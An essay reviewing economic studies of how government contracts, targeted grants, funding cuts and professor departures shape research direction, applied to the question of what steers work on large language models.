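A police contract can give a firm video of millions of faces, which is hard to buy. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the money by comparing police contracts with each other. All the firms that won contracts were paid, but those working for a prefecture with more surveillance cameras per person presumably had more video to learn from. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

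Three years after a first contract, firms with data-rich contracts had gained 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a difference equal to 20.2% of their earlier output. They had also gained 2.9 more government products, or 51.9%. After 18 months, the commercial difference was only about 0.5 products, too small to distinguish from chance.

Firms with data-scarce contracts also increased their output, by about 5.8 commercial products over the three years. The increase for firms with data-rich contracts was therefore about 7.7 products, and the extra data accounts for about a quarter of it. The rest could come from the money, the experience, the smaller amount of data that every police contract provides, or growth that would have happened anyway.

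Data can help in this way because a firm doesn't use it up. A program that learns from police video to follow a face from one camera to the next can be adapted to follow customers around a store, whereas an engineer who works for the police all day can't also work for a shop. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and managing data, which suggests they learned to handle larger collections.

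Firms with data-rich contracts were already stronger. On average they were older, had released more software, and had about $35 million in capital, compared with $20 million for firms with data-scarce contracts. The result barely changed after adjusting for these differences, or for the contract's value, the wealth of the area and the type of work. To test whether prestige was the real benefit, the study looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, and the effect remained. It also remained without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a firm's home province, where political connections might matter most.

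Another of their robustness checks is less convincing. They repeated the analysis by comparing police contracts with those from other public bodies, and argued that any bias should now run the other way because firms with data-rich police contracts had less capital than firms with data-scarce ones. But their summary table shows that the firms with data-rich contracts had more capital.

Beraja and colleagues also never saw what data any firm received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. But a city with many cameras may be a more demanding customer too. The two studies use the same firms, contracts and software records, so the second adds an explanation to the first but does not independently confirm it.

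### Paying scientists to change topic

The Chinese police bought from firms that already worked on facial recognition. A grant agency that wants researchers to switch topics has a harder task. Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School studied this difficulty in biomedicine, using targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In each grant competition, the NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

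In the first of two tests in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the agency had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. The grants therefore changed what scientists did while they were funded, but few seem to have adopted the subject permanently.

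In the second test, he inferred how much money scientists would need to change subject from the grant competitions they chose to enter. If many of them pass up a large grant on an unfamiliar subject and apply for a smaller one close to their own work, they must find it hard to switch. He estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million to change the content of their work by 30%, which is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the estimate, in which even a fairly small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

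Scientists' familiarity with a competition's subject affected whether they applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), those whose earlier work was in the top 1% for similarity to the subject were much more likely to apply. This effect was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

The $4 million pays for research as well as persuasion, so these figures don't mean that targeted grants are a waste. Myers (2020) adds in the published article, *The Elasticity of Science*, that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

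AI researchers appear to switch topics more easily than biologists. If 1,000 of them had each needed $4 million to take up language models after 2022, the total cost would have been $4 billion, nearly half of the National Science Foundation's annual budget. Yet the conference counts showed that papers on language models multiplied within three years. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and years of training, whereas a researcher who moves from translation to LLMs can keep most of their programming skills. The new methods also worked, and companies were hiring people who could use them. These may have been bigger rewards than any grant. Many of the papers came from newcomers, who had no old topic to give up. A funder who wants more work on alternatives to LLMs might therefore do better to pay for doctoral students than to persuade established researchers to move.

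### When public money falls

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for computer science research at universities from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more of the research. Babina and colleagues open with this cut in their study of what happens when private money replaces public money. Their results concern research funding in general, not AI in particular.

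The researchers used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, linked to patents, biomedical publications and tax records. They found 61 federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended on these programmes for most of their funding with 16,700 people whose programmes had no such cut.

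After a cut, the affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers. The lost papers tended to be more basic, to appear in more influential journals and to receive more citations. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the additional patents received fewer citations, influenced a narrower range of fields and were more often owned by private companies.

The chance that a researcher would start a high-tech company fell by about 80%. This is the most striking figure, but it rests on few cases. Babina and colleagues measured it by whether people worked at a brand-new high-tech firm, and in an ordinary year only about 0.23% of the people in the study did. That would be three people out of 1,300, and an 80% fall would leave fewer than one.

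A shortage of money can't explain all of this, since it should have reduced patents too. The researchers' total funding fell by only 14%, because private money made up part of the loss. In fields that received any private funding, it rose by 29%. Federal grants usually leave scientists free to publish their results or build a company on them, while corporate contracts often give the sponsor rights to the results. Of the patents that belonged to companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had paid for the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if patents had gone to companies at random.

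An agency might cut a programme because its subject has run out of promise, in which case researchers would have produced less even with full funding. Babina and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying only cuts that the government later reversed. Funding had not been declining before the cuts, and the affected researchers resembled unaffected ones. But the sample excludes programmes that never recovered, so the results apply better to interruptions than to permanent withdrawal.

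In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied the decline in US military funding for university research, which fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. ARPA turned away from broad AI projects such as Shakey in the same period. After the cuts, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had depended on military money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave, many of them for industry.

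Some of these scientists became more likely to patent, as in the study by Babina and colleagues, but science-based innovation appears to have declined across the affected technologies as a whole. Both can happen because a scientist who moves to a company may patent more while the university trains fewer successors. Patent counts from the first few years after a funding cut could therefore make the cut look harmless.

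Both studies are consistent with the profit claim, since less public money seems to have made research less basic. They measure how basic the work was and who owned it, but not which subjects researchers chose, so they can't show whether public money would protect unpopular approaches to AI.

### Professors who leave for industry

Companies may also change AI research by hiring the people who teach it. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, followed AI professors who left American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the universities they left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was statistically significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at leading universities and deep-learning specialists.

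Professors' departures for companies are less like an experiment than a thunderstorm or a reversed budget cut, because companies choose whom to hire and professors choose whether to go. A university in decline might lose both its professors and its most ambitious students. Gofman and Jin looked for changes in cities and universities that could have caused both losses, and concluded that such changes were unlikely to explain the result. They think the best explanation is that founders had learned less about AI.

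According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect was strongest when professors had left before the students enrolled, and it was largest for PhD students. This is consistent with lost teaching, since these students never met the professor. But the mix of students may also have changed. Students who hoped to start AI companies might have followed the professor's reputation to another university, in which case some of the missing start-ups would have appeared elsewhere.

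The result is also weak evidence about the kind of AI that people develop. Fewer start-ups from one university could mean fewer new ideas, or fewer small firms applying the same idea. The departing professors may also have done more at a company than they could have at a university. A better test of the route claim would be whether students who lost a professor with an unusual approach switched to the dominant one.

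### From facial recognition and biomedicine to general AI

The Chinese studies are good evidence that a large buyer can increase work on a narrow application and on related commercial products, but weaker evidence about capabilities, because they count products. A firm could release ten programs for shops, offices and car parks that all use the same ability to match faces. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they counted only major releases, and when they counted only software that recognises faces in video, which is technically harder. This suggests that some of the increase went beyond repackaging existing abilities.

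The effect of government data probably applies only partly to LLMs. Facial-recognition firms needed images that only the police could supply, whereas companies train LLMs largely on text from the internet. For some abilities, though, the state still holds data that companies lack, such as the health records and satellite images that Beraja and colleagues mention. A government could plausibly make general-purpose models better at diagnosis by giving companies access to medical records.

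The effect of government money depends on how large a customer the government is. The firms that won police contracts had an average of $26 million in capital, so one contract could matter a lot to them. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic is worth at most $200 million, about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, so it is unlikely to change the direction of the company's research. The businesses that pay for coding are a much closer equivalent to the Chinese police, although no study described here has tested their influence in the same way.

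A company with a general-purpose system also has less need to redirect its work for a new customer. A firm that sells facial recognition to the police has to build it, but a laboratory may be able to meet a new demand by adjusting a model it already has. State demand could then change the product without changing the research behind it. If the model fell short and the laboratory built new training tasks for it, demand would also influence the model's capabilities, and the training might improve other abilities that no customer had paid for.

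The growth of spending on LLMs is harder to study than any of these cases because it affected almost everyone at once. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) had this problem in *More of the same?*, when they studied how LLMs affect scientific writing. They compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields with earlier work and found that the share of text that closely resembled recent papers rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. LLMs are a plausible cause, but the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and there was no similar group of scientists without access to LLMs for comparison. The researchers say their study doesn't establish the cause.

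Access to computing power is easier to study because only some researchers get it. One could compare academics who narrowly won computing time from the NSF's pilot scheme with those who narrowly missed out. If the winners were more likely to pursue alternatives to LLMs, that would be evidence that the cost of computing had kept researchers on the dominant approach. If the winners mostly trained more LLMs, cheaper computing alone would probably not produce more variety. Either result would apply only to projects small enough for a university to run.
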